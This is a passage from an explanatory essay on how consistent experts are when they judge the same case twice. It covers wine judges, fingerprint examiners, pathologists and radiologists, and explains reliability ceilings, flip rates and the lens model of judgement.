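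The formula assumes that the added judgements are as good as the first and that their errors are independent. One person's repeated judgements don't have independent errors, because people carry their strictness and preferences over from one occasion to the next. The teachers' variance table shows how much this limits the gain in reliability. One mark from one teacher has a reliability of 0.59 as an absolute score. Having the same teacher mark the essay three times shrinks only the occasion variance and raises the reliability to 0.65. Having three different teachers mark it once each shrinks all the noise and raises the reliability to 0.81.

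Sometimes the task affects marks more than the judge does. In Brennan's invented example of a writing test, pupils' marks depended more on which essay question they answered than on who marked the essay. Each additional question would have improved the results, but using more than three raters would hardly have helped.

The formula also does not account for shared bias. The average of four foresters like Ben would be very reliable but still five metres too high.

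## How consistent are experts in practice?

Professionals in some fields repeat their own judgements much more closely than those in others. The accounting researcher Ashton reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice (2000), and later compared several professions with wine judges (2012). Average test-retest correlations in the other professions ranged from 0.91 in meteorology to 0.70 in clinical psychology, compared with 0.50 for wine judges.

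Different judges agreed less closely. The average correlation between two judges ranged from 0.75 in the best field to 0.37 in the worst, and for wine it was 0.34.

To make these correlations easier to picture, the last column below converts each one into the chance that a second set of ratings, by the same judge or a different one, would reverse the order of two cases. The conversion assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve. Random ratings would reverse half of all pairs.

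| | Average correlation | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist, judging twice | 0.91 | 14% |
| Clinical psychologist, judging twice | 0.70 | 25% |
| Wine judge, judging twice | 0.50 | 33% |
| Two judges, best field outside wine | 0.75 | 23% |
| Two judges, worst field outside wine | 0.37 | 38% |
| Two wine judges | 0.34 | 39% |

The two wine figures also allow a rough split of the variation in a single score, leaving aside each judge's general strictness. About 34% comes from differences between wines that the judges agree on. Another 16% (0.50 − 0.34) comes from lasting personal taste, which a judge repeats but other judges do not share, and the remaining 50% is momentary error. These shares are approximate because the two averages may not come from the same tastings. On these figures, judges' own inconsistency matters about three times as much as differences in taste,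 the usual explanation for disagreement about wine.

Ashton also found 25 studies outside wine that measured both kinds of correlation. In all 25, judges agreed with themselves at least as closely as they agreed with each other. We would expect this, because a judge brings the same opinions to both judgements, and other judges may not share them.

### Three glasses from one bottle

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes the best-known test of wine judges. Hodgson tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a series of 30 wines, three of them poured from the same bottle.

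Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold, and the rest fell in between.

Ashton reports that judges in the same experiment repeated themselves 18% of the time. This is compatible with the 10% figure if 10% is the share of judges who were consistent and 18% is the share of three-glass sets that were scored consistently. A judge who repeats a score on one set can still fail to on the next, so a smaller share of judges than of sets would be consistent.

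Giving the same medal to three glasses of a wine is also harder than giving it to two. Suppose a judge gives a certain wine a silver 70% of the time and a bronze 30% of the time. Two glasses of it will get the same medal in 58% of tests, but three glasses will in only 37%. Most studies of other professions have experts judge each case twice, and Hodgson's judges would have looked more consistent if he had done the same.

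The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. This may be partly because everything below a bronze counts as "no medal", so a judge's opinion of a poor wine can change a lot without changing the result. Hodgson also analysed the variance in each panel's scores and concluded that only about half of the panels based their awards solely on the quality of the wine.

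### Lynx, fingerprints and biopsies

The species of an animal in a photograph is a matter of fact, whereas wine quality is partly a matter of taste. In *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, Gooliaff and Hodges (2018) asked 27 biologists to classify photographs as bobcat, Canada lynx or unknown. The two cats look alike, although lynx have larger paws and longer legs. Ten weeks later, the biologists classified 40 of the photographs again in a new order, without knowing they were repeats.

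None of the biologists gave the same 40 answers both times. They changed an average of seven answers, with a range of one to fifteen. The kappa between a biologist's first and second answers averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.29 to 0.94. All the photographs were in focus and showed a single adult animal, so ordinary pictures from automatic cameras would probably have produced more changes.

The biologists seem to have differed in consistency, but chance could explain as much as half of the variance in how many answers they changed. If all 27 had been equally consistent, the number of changed answers would still have varied by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 2.4. The actual standard deviation was 3.4.

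Gooliaff and Hodges could not check which answers were right, because members of the public had sent in the photographs. Fingerprint researchers can take prints from known fingers, so they know which pairs match. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. Each examiner compared 25 pairs from the first test without knowing they were repeats. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the kind people leave by accident at a crime scene, and a clearer print from a known person.

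Fingerprint examiners repeated 89% of their correct identifications and about 91% of their correct exclusions (decisions that the prints came from different fingers). When they changed their minds, they usually moved to or from "inconclusive" rather than from one definite answer to the opposite one.

The examiners repeated their errors much less often than their correct decisions. The retest included 226 pairs that an examiner had wrongly excluded the first time. The examiners wrongly excluded 68 of these (30%) again and correctly identified 47. For the other 111, they called the comparison inconclusive or the latent print unusable. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated 19% of the errors, so asking a colleague catches somewhat more of them than asking the same examiner again. Wrongful identifications were very rare, and examiners repeated none of the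 four retested.

Pathologists show a similar pattern. In an American experiment, 49 pathologists each diagnosed glass slides of 60 breast biopsies, then diagnosed the same slides again at least nine months later. The table compares their results with those of the fingerprint examiners. Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, and ductal carcinoma in situ is a growth of cancerous cells that has not spread beyond the milk ducts.

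| Judgement | Same expert gives it again | Another expert gives it too |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy: invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Biopsy: ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Biopsy: atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Biopsy: benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |
| Fingerprints: identification, easier pairs | 92% | 85% |
| Fingerprints: identification, difficult pairs | 69% | 55% |
| Fingerprints: exclusion, easier pairs | 88% | 77% |
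| Fingerprints: exclusion, difficult pairs | 70% | 50% |

These two studies can separate lasting disagreement from momentary error, which a one-round noise audit can't do. For atypia, a pathologist contradicted their own earlier diagnosis 47% of the time, and a second pathologist contradicted it 57% of the time. Across the four diagnoses, pathologists contradicted themselves 70% to 82% as often as a colleague contradicted them. Ulery and colleagues found a ratio of about 70% for prints from different fingers. So even if all the experts had shared the same standards, most of the disagreement would probably have remained. When a second pathologist gives a patient a different diagnosis, the two doctors don't necessarily hold different views about such slides, since the first might also have changed the diagnosis on another day.

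But examiners also differ in lasting ways. Some require more evidence than others before they reach a conclusion, and these thresholds are stable enough for researchers to measure.

*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, June 2026) analyses a much larger set of repeat readings, from courses in 2016 and 2017 that taught pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1. This share helps determine whether a patient can receive the drug pembrolizumab. About 300 pathologists scored 15 slides on the first day of a two-day course and scored them again under different labels on the second, producing 4,441 pairs of readings.

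The pathologists' two scores fell on the same side of the 1% cutoff in 95.9% of pairs (kappa 0.87), and on the same side of the 50% cutoff in 91.4% (kappa 0.83). Many of the slides had scores near a cutoff, which makes this consistency more impressive. But the pathologists had just completed the same training, had only one night to forget the slides, and needed to agree with their own earlier answers at least 85% of the time to earn a certificate. The firm that ran the courses also analysed the results, and the drug's manufacturer sponsored the training. The figures are best taken as what pathologists can do under favourable conditions, and everyday consistency is probably lower.

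### Estimates in hours

Professionals who give a number have more room to contradict themselves. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein cite a 71% difference between software developers' estimates, which comes from Grimstad and Jørgensen's *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*. Over three half-day sessions about a month apart, seven experienced developers estimated the hours they would need for each of 60 programming tasks, six of which appeared twice.

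For one of those six tasks, one developer's estimate fell from 80 hours to 30, another's rose from 16 to 40, and a third's was 40 both times. Of the 42 pairs of estimates, seven were identical, and in 15 the larger was at least double the smaller. Each of the seven developers had at least one pair that far apart.

The 71% is a mean, and a few very large differences raised it. The median was 50%. When Grimstad and Jørgensen added up each developer's six estimates, as a manager would to plan a project, the median difference between the two totals was 36%. Some of the differences cancelled out, but a project that a developer estimated at 100 hours in one month could still easily be estimated at 136 in another.

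Seven developers are too few to represent a profession, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Three had been accurate in an earlier experiment, three had been inaccurate, and one was in the middle. But the developers were paid for their time, had clear specifications, and almost all considered the tasks typical of their work, so haste and bad instructions are unlikely to explain the gaps.

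### What makes a judgement easier to repeat?

Experts seem to be only slightly more consistent when the interval between two judgements is short. In the fingerprint study, examiners also decided whether each latent print was clear enough to identify someone. Some of them saw the same print twice during the first test, typically a week apart, and gave the same answer 92.2% of the time. After seven months the figure was 89.7%. About three quarters of the inconsistency was already present after a week, so forgetting, new training and slow changes of standards can explain only a small part of it. In the lynx study, one photograph appeared twice in the same session by mistake, and three of the 27 biologists classified it differently the second time.

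Difficulty matters much more. Examiners repeated 92% of their identifications on pairs they had rated easy or medium, but only 69% on pairs they had rated difficult. They evidently had some idea which decisions they were less likely to repeat, so a laboratory could use their ratings to choose which comparisons to check.

The inconsistency was also concentrated in particular prints. The examiners at first agreed unanimously on whether 107 of the latent prints were clear enough for an identification, and on retest at least one examiner changed their mind about only three of those. Agreement between experts also varied with difficulty when Gooliaff and Hodges asked them to tell lynx from bobcats in photographs. Kappa was 0.77 for winter pictures and 0.36 for summer ones, probably because the lynx's browner summer coat looks more like a bobcat's.

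Judgements in the middle of a scale are the least stable. Examiners could call a latent print good enough to identify someone, good enough only to rule someone out, or useless. They repeated 93% of their "identify" verdicts and 85% of their "useless" verdicts, but only 55% of their "rule out only" verdicts. Pathologists repeated 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, which lies between benign tissue and cancer.

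Experts can be less consistent on middling cases even if they see them as clearly as extreme ones. Suppose a pathologist's impression of a slide varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one unit, and the middle category is two units wide. A slide at the centre of that category will get the middle diagnosis only 68% of the time, because the impression can fall outside either boundary. A slide two units beyond a boundary will get the extreme diagnosis 98% of the time. The pathologist's impression varies equally for both slides, but only the first is close enough to a boundary for that variation to change the diagnosis often.

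Pathologists can also split over a borderline case. The three experts who set the reference scores for the PD-L1 courses scored one slide at 60%. The pathologists who took the courses scored it at 44.6% on average, and almost half put it below the 50% cutoff.

The effect of group discussion is harder to measure. Discussion can bring experts' answers closer together without making any individual expert more consistent, and answers can also converge without discussion. Gooliaff and Hodges told their biologists not to consult anyone, yet the kappa between them rose from 0.55 to 0.63 when they classified the 40 photographs again. The rise could be chance, but if the biologists had met in between, people would probably have attributed it to the meeting. The PD-L1 courses included group discussion of practice slides, but all the pathologists took part, so there was no comparison group to show how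 much it helped.

Experts who confer sometimes also get new evidence. Eight biologists in Prince George, Canada, split four to four over a photograph of a cat, and moved towards "bobcat" after seeing more pictures that showed its paws. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would need to have two groups of experts judge the same cases twice and let only one group discuss similar cases in between.

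### Which professions can we compare?

Most rankings of the professions by these figures would be unsafe. The choice of measure alone can change how consistent a group looks. Grimstad and Jørgensen divided the larger of each pair of developers' estimates by the smaller and subtracted one, which gave a mean difference of 71%. The noise index used in the audits of financial firms gives a mean of 44% for the same 42 pairs. That is close to the 48% between different employees at one of those firms, whereas 71% would look far worse.

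The correlation between the developers' first and second estimates was 0.7, the same as Ashton's average for clinical psychologists. It was this high even though the developers often doubled or halved their own figures, mainly because the tasks ranged from about an hour's work to several days' and the developers could tell a small task from a large one.

The number of categories also affects measured consistency. Fingerprint examiners repeated 89.7% of their decisions about the clarity of latent prints when there were two categories, and 84.6% when researchers analysed the same decisions with three.

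The choice of cases may matter most. Ulery and colleagues deliberately chose difficult fingerprints, and point out that obvious ones would have raised agreement. Repeat rates of about 90% for fingerprints and 84% for benign biopsies therefore don't show that fingerprint examiners are more consistent than pathologists, because the order could reverse with easier slides or harder prints.

Ashton's averages are all correlations, which avoids one of these problems. But the range of cases still affects them, so the meteorologists' 0.91 may be partly due to weather varying more plainly than patients do. Ashton also found that the studies differed greatly in design and quality, and that reliability depended on whether the repeats came in the same session or on separate occasions. In 2000 he described knowledge of the whole subject as "quite meager". Such differences probably don't explain the whole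 gap between 0.91 and 0.50, but smaller gaps between fields may mean very little.

Comparisons within one study are safer as long as the judges, cases and measure stay the same, as they do in the finding that experts agree with themselves more than with each other. But a change of cases can mislead even within a study. When the biologists in the lynx study did not know where photographs came from, their kappa was 0.55 for pictures from southern British Columbia and 0.04 for pictures from the north. Yet they were unanimous on one of the 20 southern pictures and two of the 20 northern ones. Bobcats are probably absent from the north, so nearly all the northern pictures showed lynx, and the low kappa is an example of the kappa paradox.

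## Why does inconsistency limit accuracy, and why does consistency not guarantee it?

A doctor who often gives conflicting diagnoses of the same patient must often be wrong, so inconsistency puts an upper limit on accuracy. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a doctor who always gives the same patient the same diagnosis could still be wrong every time. How to calculate the upper limit depends on whether the judge rates cases on a scale or answers yes or no.

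### The ceiling on ratings

Classical test theory divides each rating into two parts:

rating = true score + momentary error

*Reliability* (2024) defines a judge's "true score" for a case as the average that their ratings would approach over endless repeats, if earlier ratings had no effect on later ones. The name is misleading, because this average can differ from the truth about the case. Ben, the forester who overestimates every tree by five metres, has a true score of 15 metres for a tree that is 10 metres tall.

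Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores. Wine judges have an average reliability of about 0.50, so half the variance in their scores is momentary error. Because this error is unrelated to the quality of the wine, quality can account for at most the other half. The share of variance that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, so the correlation between a judge's scores and the real quality of the wines cannot exceed the square root of 0.50, or about 0.71.

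The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let c be the correlation between a judge's true scores and the truth. Momentary error doesn't change how the ratings covary with the truth, but it spreads them out, and a correlation divides the covariance by the spread. So

correlation of ratings with the truth = c × √reliability

Since c cannot be greater than 1, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. Applied to the averages from Ashton's reviews, it gives:

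| | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Clinical psychologist | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Wine judge | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A judge reaches the accuracy ceiling set by reliability only if their true scores correlate perfectly with the truth, so most judges are probably well below it. A less consistent judge can also be the more accurate one. For example, if a judge has a reliability of 0.91 and true scores that correlate with the truth at 0.5, their ratings correlate with the truth at 0.48. If another judge has a reliability of 0.50 but true scores that correlate at 0.9, their ratings correlate at 0.64.

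The ceiling assumes that momentary errors are unrelated to the truth, to the true scores and to each other. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, a classic textbook, uses similar assumptions to show that errors of observation make an observed correlation lower than the true one. Collecting more cases does not correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the lowered correlation more precise.

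Real judgements can break these assumptions. A judge who remembers earlier answers will repeat them too closely, which makes the calculated ceiling too high. The calculated ceiling can also be too low, as it is for Cleo, the erratic forester. Her two sets of estimates correlate at 0.20, which implies a ceiling of 0.45, yet her first-visit estimates correlate at 0.89 with the true heights. The errors in this invented example are not independent, because her second-visit errors exactly reverse her first-visit errors. With only four trees, a judge could also exceed the ceiling by luck.

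The ceiling applies to correlations, so it doesn't reflect errors that are the same for every case, such as Ben's extra five metres. The wine judge's ceiling of 0.71 is for a single score, and averaging four independent scores from the same judge would raise it to 0.89. If the standard is itself a noisy rating, as it can be when developers score an AI system against expert labels, the ceiling falls to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

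### The ceiling on yes-or-no answers

Suppose a radiologist has a probability P of being right about a certain X-ray each time she sees it, and does not remember her earlier answer. She changes her answer if she is right and then wrong, or wrong and then right. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, write the probability of a flip as:

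I = P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P)

If a judge answers the same yes-or-no question twice, with an independent 90% chance of being right each time, her two answers will differ 18% of the time. If her chance of being right is 50%, they will differ half the time, which is the maximum. If it is 10%, they will again differ 18% of the time, because she nearly always gives the same wrong answer.

We can reverse the formula to find the range of accuracy that a flip rate F allows:

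highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(1 − 2F)) / 2

The lowest possible accuracy has a minus sign in place of the plus.

| Flip rate | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 21% | 12% | 88% |
| 40% | 28% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A judge who flips on 21% of cases can be right at most 88% of the time if the two answers to each case are independent. Without that assumption, the limit is 89.5%, because each flip contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 10.5% of all the answers are wrong. Assuming independence gives a slightly lower limit because a judge who is sometimes wrong about a case will then occasionally be wrong about it twice.

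The range of possible accuracy in the table widens as the flip rate falls. A judge who flips half the time must be right half the time, whereas one who never flips could have any accuracy. A high flip rate is therefore strong evidence that a judge is often wrong, but a low flip rate is weak evidence that a judge is usually right.

Two judges with the same accuracy can also have very different flip rates. Suppose Hana and Ivan are both right 70% of the time. Hana has a 70% chance of being right on each case, so she flips on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. Ivan is always right on the same 70% of cases and always wrong on the other 30%, so he never flips.

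Hana and Ivan are equally good if we need only one answer about a randomly chosen case. But if we can ask several times, Hana is better. The majority of five independent answers from her is right 84% of the time, and with enough answers the majority would be right about every case. Five answers from Ivan are no better than one. Someone who did not know the right answers and chose the more consistent judge would choose Ivan.

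The difference between them comes from how much the chance of being right varies between cases:

flip rate = 2A(1 − A) − 2 × variance of P across cases

Here A is the judge's average accuracy. The variance is zero for Hana and 0.21 for Ivan, the largest possible value for a judge who is right 70% of the time. So to predict how often real experts flip, we need to know how their errors are distributed across cases.

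### Kind and wicked cases

A case is called kind if most judges get it right and wicked if most get it wrong. A wicked X-ray might show a harmless shadow that looks exactly like a tumour.

Litvinova and colleagues use the psychologist Asher Koriat's self-consistency model to explain how judges behave on both types. In this model, a judge considers an odd number of cues, such as the shape and edges of a mass, and gives the answer that most of them favour. When the judge sees the case again, they may happen to think of different cues, most of which may favour a different answer.

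The table shows what happens if each cue has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer in a kind case and a 40% chance in a wicked one.

| Cues considered | Accuracy, kind case | Accuracy, wicked case | Flip rate, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 46% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% | 41% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 26% |

Considering more cues makes a judge more consistent on both kind and wicked cases, but more accurate only on kind ones. A thorough judge reliably reaches the wrong answer on wicked cases, which a careless judge sometimes gets right by luck. For the same reason, a larger panel that votes does worse on wicked cases.

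Confidence in the model depends on how far the cues agree:

confidence = 1 − √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of cues that favour the judge's answer. Confidence is 1 if all seven cues agree and 0.51 if they split four to three. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. The model therefore predicts that judges will be most confident and most consistent on cases where experts agree, even if the experts are wrong.

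The model assumes that all experts consider the same number of cues, and that the cues are independent and equally informative. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true. Litvinova and colleagues argue that relaxing them would change the numbers but not the general pattern, and that several other models of decision-making predict the same pattern. The pattern might not hold for judges who decide in some other way, such as by comparing a case with others they remember.

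### Radiologists and spines

Litvinova and colleagues tested these predictions by reanalysing two earlier studies in which experts judged the same images twice and the correct answers were known from follow-up.

In one study, 102 American radiologists each read 109 mammograms and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. Three to nine months later, they read a set of 110 that included up to 58 of the same images, without being told about the repeats. The median radiologist changed their decision on 21% of the repeated mammograms, and half of the radiologists changed between 14% and 28%.

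In the other study, 13 chiropractors and radiologists looked for serious abnormalities in 300 X-rays of the lower spine, then judged all 300 again three months later. The median flip rate was 13%, and half of the experts had rates between 9% and 15%.

In both studies, experts changed their answers most often on the cases that had most divided the group the first time. They were also less confident about these cases, although they did not know how anyone else had answered. On mammograms that most radiologists got wrong, individual radiologists were more consistent when more of the group agreed on the wrong answer, as the model predicts. The spine results suggested the same pattern but were less conclusive, because there were few X-rays that most people got wrong and only 13 people had judged each X-ray.

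How often experts flipped varied much more from case to case than from expert to expert, so an expert's flip rate may reflect the cases in the test more than the expert.

Median accuracy on the repeated mammograms was 72% the first time and 68% the second, well below the 88% ceiling for a flip rate of 21%. If we treat these medians as one typical radiologist who is right 70% of the time, her flip rate is halfway between Hana's 42% and Ivan's 0%. She would repeat about 85% of her right answers and 65% of her wrong ones, whereas the fingerprint examiners repeated only 30% of their wrongful exclusions.

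These accuracy figures can overstate skill. All the repeated mammograms came from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years, so the only possible mistake was to recall a healthy woman. A radiologist who recalled nobody would have been perfectly accurate and consistent on these images, but would have missed every cancer in the rest of the set. In the spine study, median accuracy was 86% in the first session, but 250 of the 300 X-rays were normal, so someone who called every X-ray normal would have been right 83% of the time and never changed an answer.

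Litvinova and colleagues also tested what to do when an expert gives two conflicting answers. In both studies, choosing the more confident answer was clearly better than choosing at random. It was also more accurate than keeping the first answer on kind cases, and about as accurate on wicked cases, where the model predicts it should be less accurate. Because most cases are kind in most fields, they recommend asking experts to reassess cases they feel unsure about and then using the more confident answer. Reassessing the others has little benefit, since experts seldom change a confident answer.

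### The lens model

The ceiling shows the least amount of accuracy that inconsistency could remove, but not how much more accurate a particular judge would be without it. The lens model, which researchers developed from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, is one way to estimate that improvement. It compares how a judge uses the available cues with how those cues relate to the outcome.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used it to analyse the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted two linear formulas, each a weighted sum of the 11 scores. One predicted the patients' diagnoses, and the other predicted a psychologist's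 ratings.

The lens model equation combines these formulas to explain the judge's accuracy:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Meaning | Average for the 29 psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | How well a linear formula can predict the outcome from the cues | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | How well a linear formula can predict the judge's ratings from the cues | 0.77 |
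| G | How closely the predictions of the two formulas correlate | 0.68 |
| C | How closely the parts that the two formulas miss correlate | 0.08 |

The equation follows from splitting both the outcome and the ratings into a part that the cues predict linearly and a remainder. The remainders are by construction uncorrelated with the cues, and so with the predicted parts. This leaves only the correlation between the two predicted parts, which gives the G term, and the correlation between the two remainders, which gives the C term. For the psychologists, the G term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the C term is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. Their sum is 0.29, which matches the actual 0.28 apart from rounding.

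G is high when a judge gives the cues appropriate weights. C is positive when the judge knows something useful that the linear formula leaves out, such as that two scores together are more alarming than either alone.

Many researchers call Rₛ "consistency", but a judge could repeat every answer exactly and still have a low Rₛ. Momentary errors lower it, and so does following a stable rule that a linear formula can't express. Goldberg cites earlier research in which linear formulas predicted many clinical judgements about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, so in those tasks most of the shortfall in Rₛ probably came from momentary error.

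### Replacing judges with models of themselves

A formula that imitates a judge always gives the same answer to the same cues. If it replaces the judge, Rₛ becomes 1 and the C term disappears, which leaves an accuracy of G × Rₑ. Researchers call this replacement "bootstrapping". The change in accuracy is

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Replacing Goldberg's typical psychologist with a linear model of that psychologist's ratings raises the correlation with the diagnosis from 0.28 to 0.31. Using the same weights every time adds 0.07, and losing whatever the linear formula misses subtracts 0.05. Goldberg needed only the psychologists' own ratings to build these models, not the patients' diagnoses.

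The gain was small, but the model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of the 29 comparisons. When Goldberg built each model from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist 79% of the time, so the result did not depend on testing the models on the patients he had used to build them.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the error, and it worked better than modelling one psychologist. The average rating correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses. A model of that average reached only 0.33, presumably because it had little random error left to remove but still lost the psychologists' useful nonlinear knowledge.

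All 29 models were perfectly consistent, yet their accuracy ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. Removing inconsistency did not correct the weights a psychologist gave to the scores, so a model of an inaccurate psychologist was still inaccurate. Even the best linear formula for these patients reached only 0.46, because the 11 scores did not contain enough information for it to do better. Rₛ also did not show which psychologists were the most accurate. Studies of repeated judgements test that question more directly.

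A model of a judge may do well partly because almost any sensible weighting of the right cues does well. Dawes found in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that linear formulas can beat clinical intuition even when the weights are far from optimal, for instance when every cue counts equally. The success of these models therefore does not prove that judges have good rules that they apply inconsistently.

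### How large is the gain?

Later reviews found gains of a similar size. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks. The average correlation with the outcome was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of those judges. The gain was larger when judges were inexperienced, had no opportunity to learn, or were less predictable than the outcome. But 208 of the tasks came from laboratories, where researchers often designed the outcome to follow a linear formula, which favours the models.

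*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analysed 52 tasks that resembled real decisions, excluding studies that gave judges feedback. Models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13).

| | Average gain in correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
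| Experts | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| All judges | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The gain for experts was small enough to be due to chance. But the experts and novices mostly performed different tasks, so expertise may not explain why the novices gained more. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and other distortions in a smaller set of studies, the overall gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained slightly more than novices. They consider the corrected estimate more accurate, but it assumes error-free measurements. An organisation that replaced its judges with models would probably see a gain closer to 0.07.

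The gain also varied between studies. In four weather-forecasting tasks it was zero, probably because forecasters are already so consistent that a model has little error to remove. Two studies of clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests gave opposite results. In one, the models did worse than the clinicians, by 0.14 and 0.17, so the clinicians' judgements must have contained valid information that the models missed. In the other, the models did better by 0.05.

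A judge who uses the cues more consistently gains little accuracy if they weight those cues poorly. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts followed a linear rule more closely than novices. But the experts' weights matched the outcome no better than the novices' did, and the experts were no more accurate overall.

### When a better judge looks less consistent

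Some features that make a judge more accurate, such as using a finer scale, can also make the judge appear less consistent. If Ada, the most accurate of the foresters, had only called each tree "short" or "tall", with the boundary at 16 metres, she would have repeated all four answers instead of two. But her answers would not have shown that one of the short trees was four metres taller than the other.

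A judge who is more sensitive to real differences can also flip more often. Suppose 10% of patients have a tumour. Dr Jansen detects 80% of tumours and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, while Dr Kaya detects only 20% of tumours and clears 98% of healthy patients. If each doctor's errors are independent and equally likely for all patients of the same kind, the results are:

| | Dr Jansen | Dr Kaya |
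|---|---|---|
| Tumours detected | 80% | 20% |
| Flip rate | 19% | 7% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 90% |

Dr Kaya looks better on both consistency and overall accuracy because she calls nearly everyone healthy, but she misses four tumours in five. Both doctors flip on 32% of the patients with tumours, so the whole difference in their flip rates comes from the healthy patients. To compare the two doctors fairly, a researcher should report flip rates separately for patients with and without tumours.

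Two presentations of a case may also differ slightly without the researcher realising. A wine warms in the glass, and a patient's joint may be stiffer in the morning than in the afternoon. A judge who notices the difference will give a different answer, and so will look less consistent than one who misses it.

Judges who have to find the relevant information themselves may vary more for a similar reason. In tasks with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth compared judges who were given the cue values with judges who had to work them out, for example by assessing a person or scene directly.

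| | Received the cue values | Worked them out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (rₐ) | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Match between weights (G) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Linear predictability of the judge (Rₛ) | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The judges who worked out the cues for themselves were less predictable but more accurate. They may have noticed useful information that the researchers left out of the formulas. But the two groups performed different tasks, and Rₛ does not directly measure whether judges repeat their answers, so this is only suggestive evidence about consistency.

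Learning has the clearest effect, because a judge who corrects a mistake has to change an answer. In the spine study, median accuracy rose from 86% in the first session to 91% in the second, while experts changed 13% of their answers. If we treat these medians as one typical expert, about 9% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, so more than two thirds of the changes were improvements. The experts may have learned something in the three months between sessions, or they may have become more willing to call an X-ray normal, which was usually the right answer.

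When the right answers are unknown, two rounds of judgements are not enough to tell whether a judge changed an answer because of learning or noise. A third round can help, because a judge who has learned something will mostly keep the second answer, while one whose answers vary at random will keep changing them.

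## Are the most accurate judges the most consistent ones?

Accurate judges seem to be somewhat more consistent than inaccurate ones, but the evidence is limited and there are clear exceptions. Very few studies have measured both how often each expert is right and how often that expert gives the same judgement when judging the same case again. Most studies compare groups, such as experts and novices.

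The question can compare experts with novices, accurate experts with inaccurate ones, or experienced experts with less experienced ones, and the answers may differ. For example, practice could teach members of a profession to apply the same rule every time, which would make them more consistent than novices. But if the rule is poor, they will be no more accurate than novices, and the most consistent of them may not be the most accurate.

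### What a study has to measure

Measuring accuracy requires an independent standard, such as what surgeons find when they operate or the known species of an insect. If researchers score judges against the average opinion of a panel, a judge who shares the panel's mistakes will look accurate.

Researchers should also measure accuracy and consistency on different cases, because otherwise luck can create a link between them. Suppose a group of radiologists read the same X-rays twice, and each has a 90% chance of being right every time. Some will make more mistakes than others in the first round. Most of those mistakes will not recur in the second round, so the unlucky radiologists will also change more answers. First-round accuracy will correlate with consistency at about 0.62, although nobody is really better or more consistent than anyone else. If the researchers average accuracy over both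 rounds, the correlation rises to 0.88.

The judges also have to differ in skill, since consistency cannot predict accuracy if everyone is equally accurate. Finally, each judge needs enough cases for a stable estimate. When accuracy and consistency come from different cases,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of consistency scores)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in judges' scores that comes from real differences between the judges. If the true correlation between accuracy and consistency is 0.6, and the measures of the two have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.23. They would need roughly 145 judges for a good chance of detecting it, and most studies of repeated judgements have far fewer.

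### Experts and novices

Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016), in *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, showed 47 people 20 pairs of bumblebee pictures from two field guides. In half the pairs, both pictures showed the same species. Participants could answer "same", "different" or "don't know", and went through all the pairs three times. Seven were experts, who could name about 21 British species on average. The other 40 averaged fewer than one.

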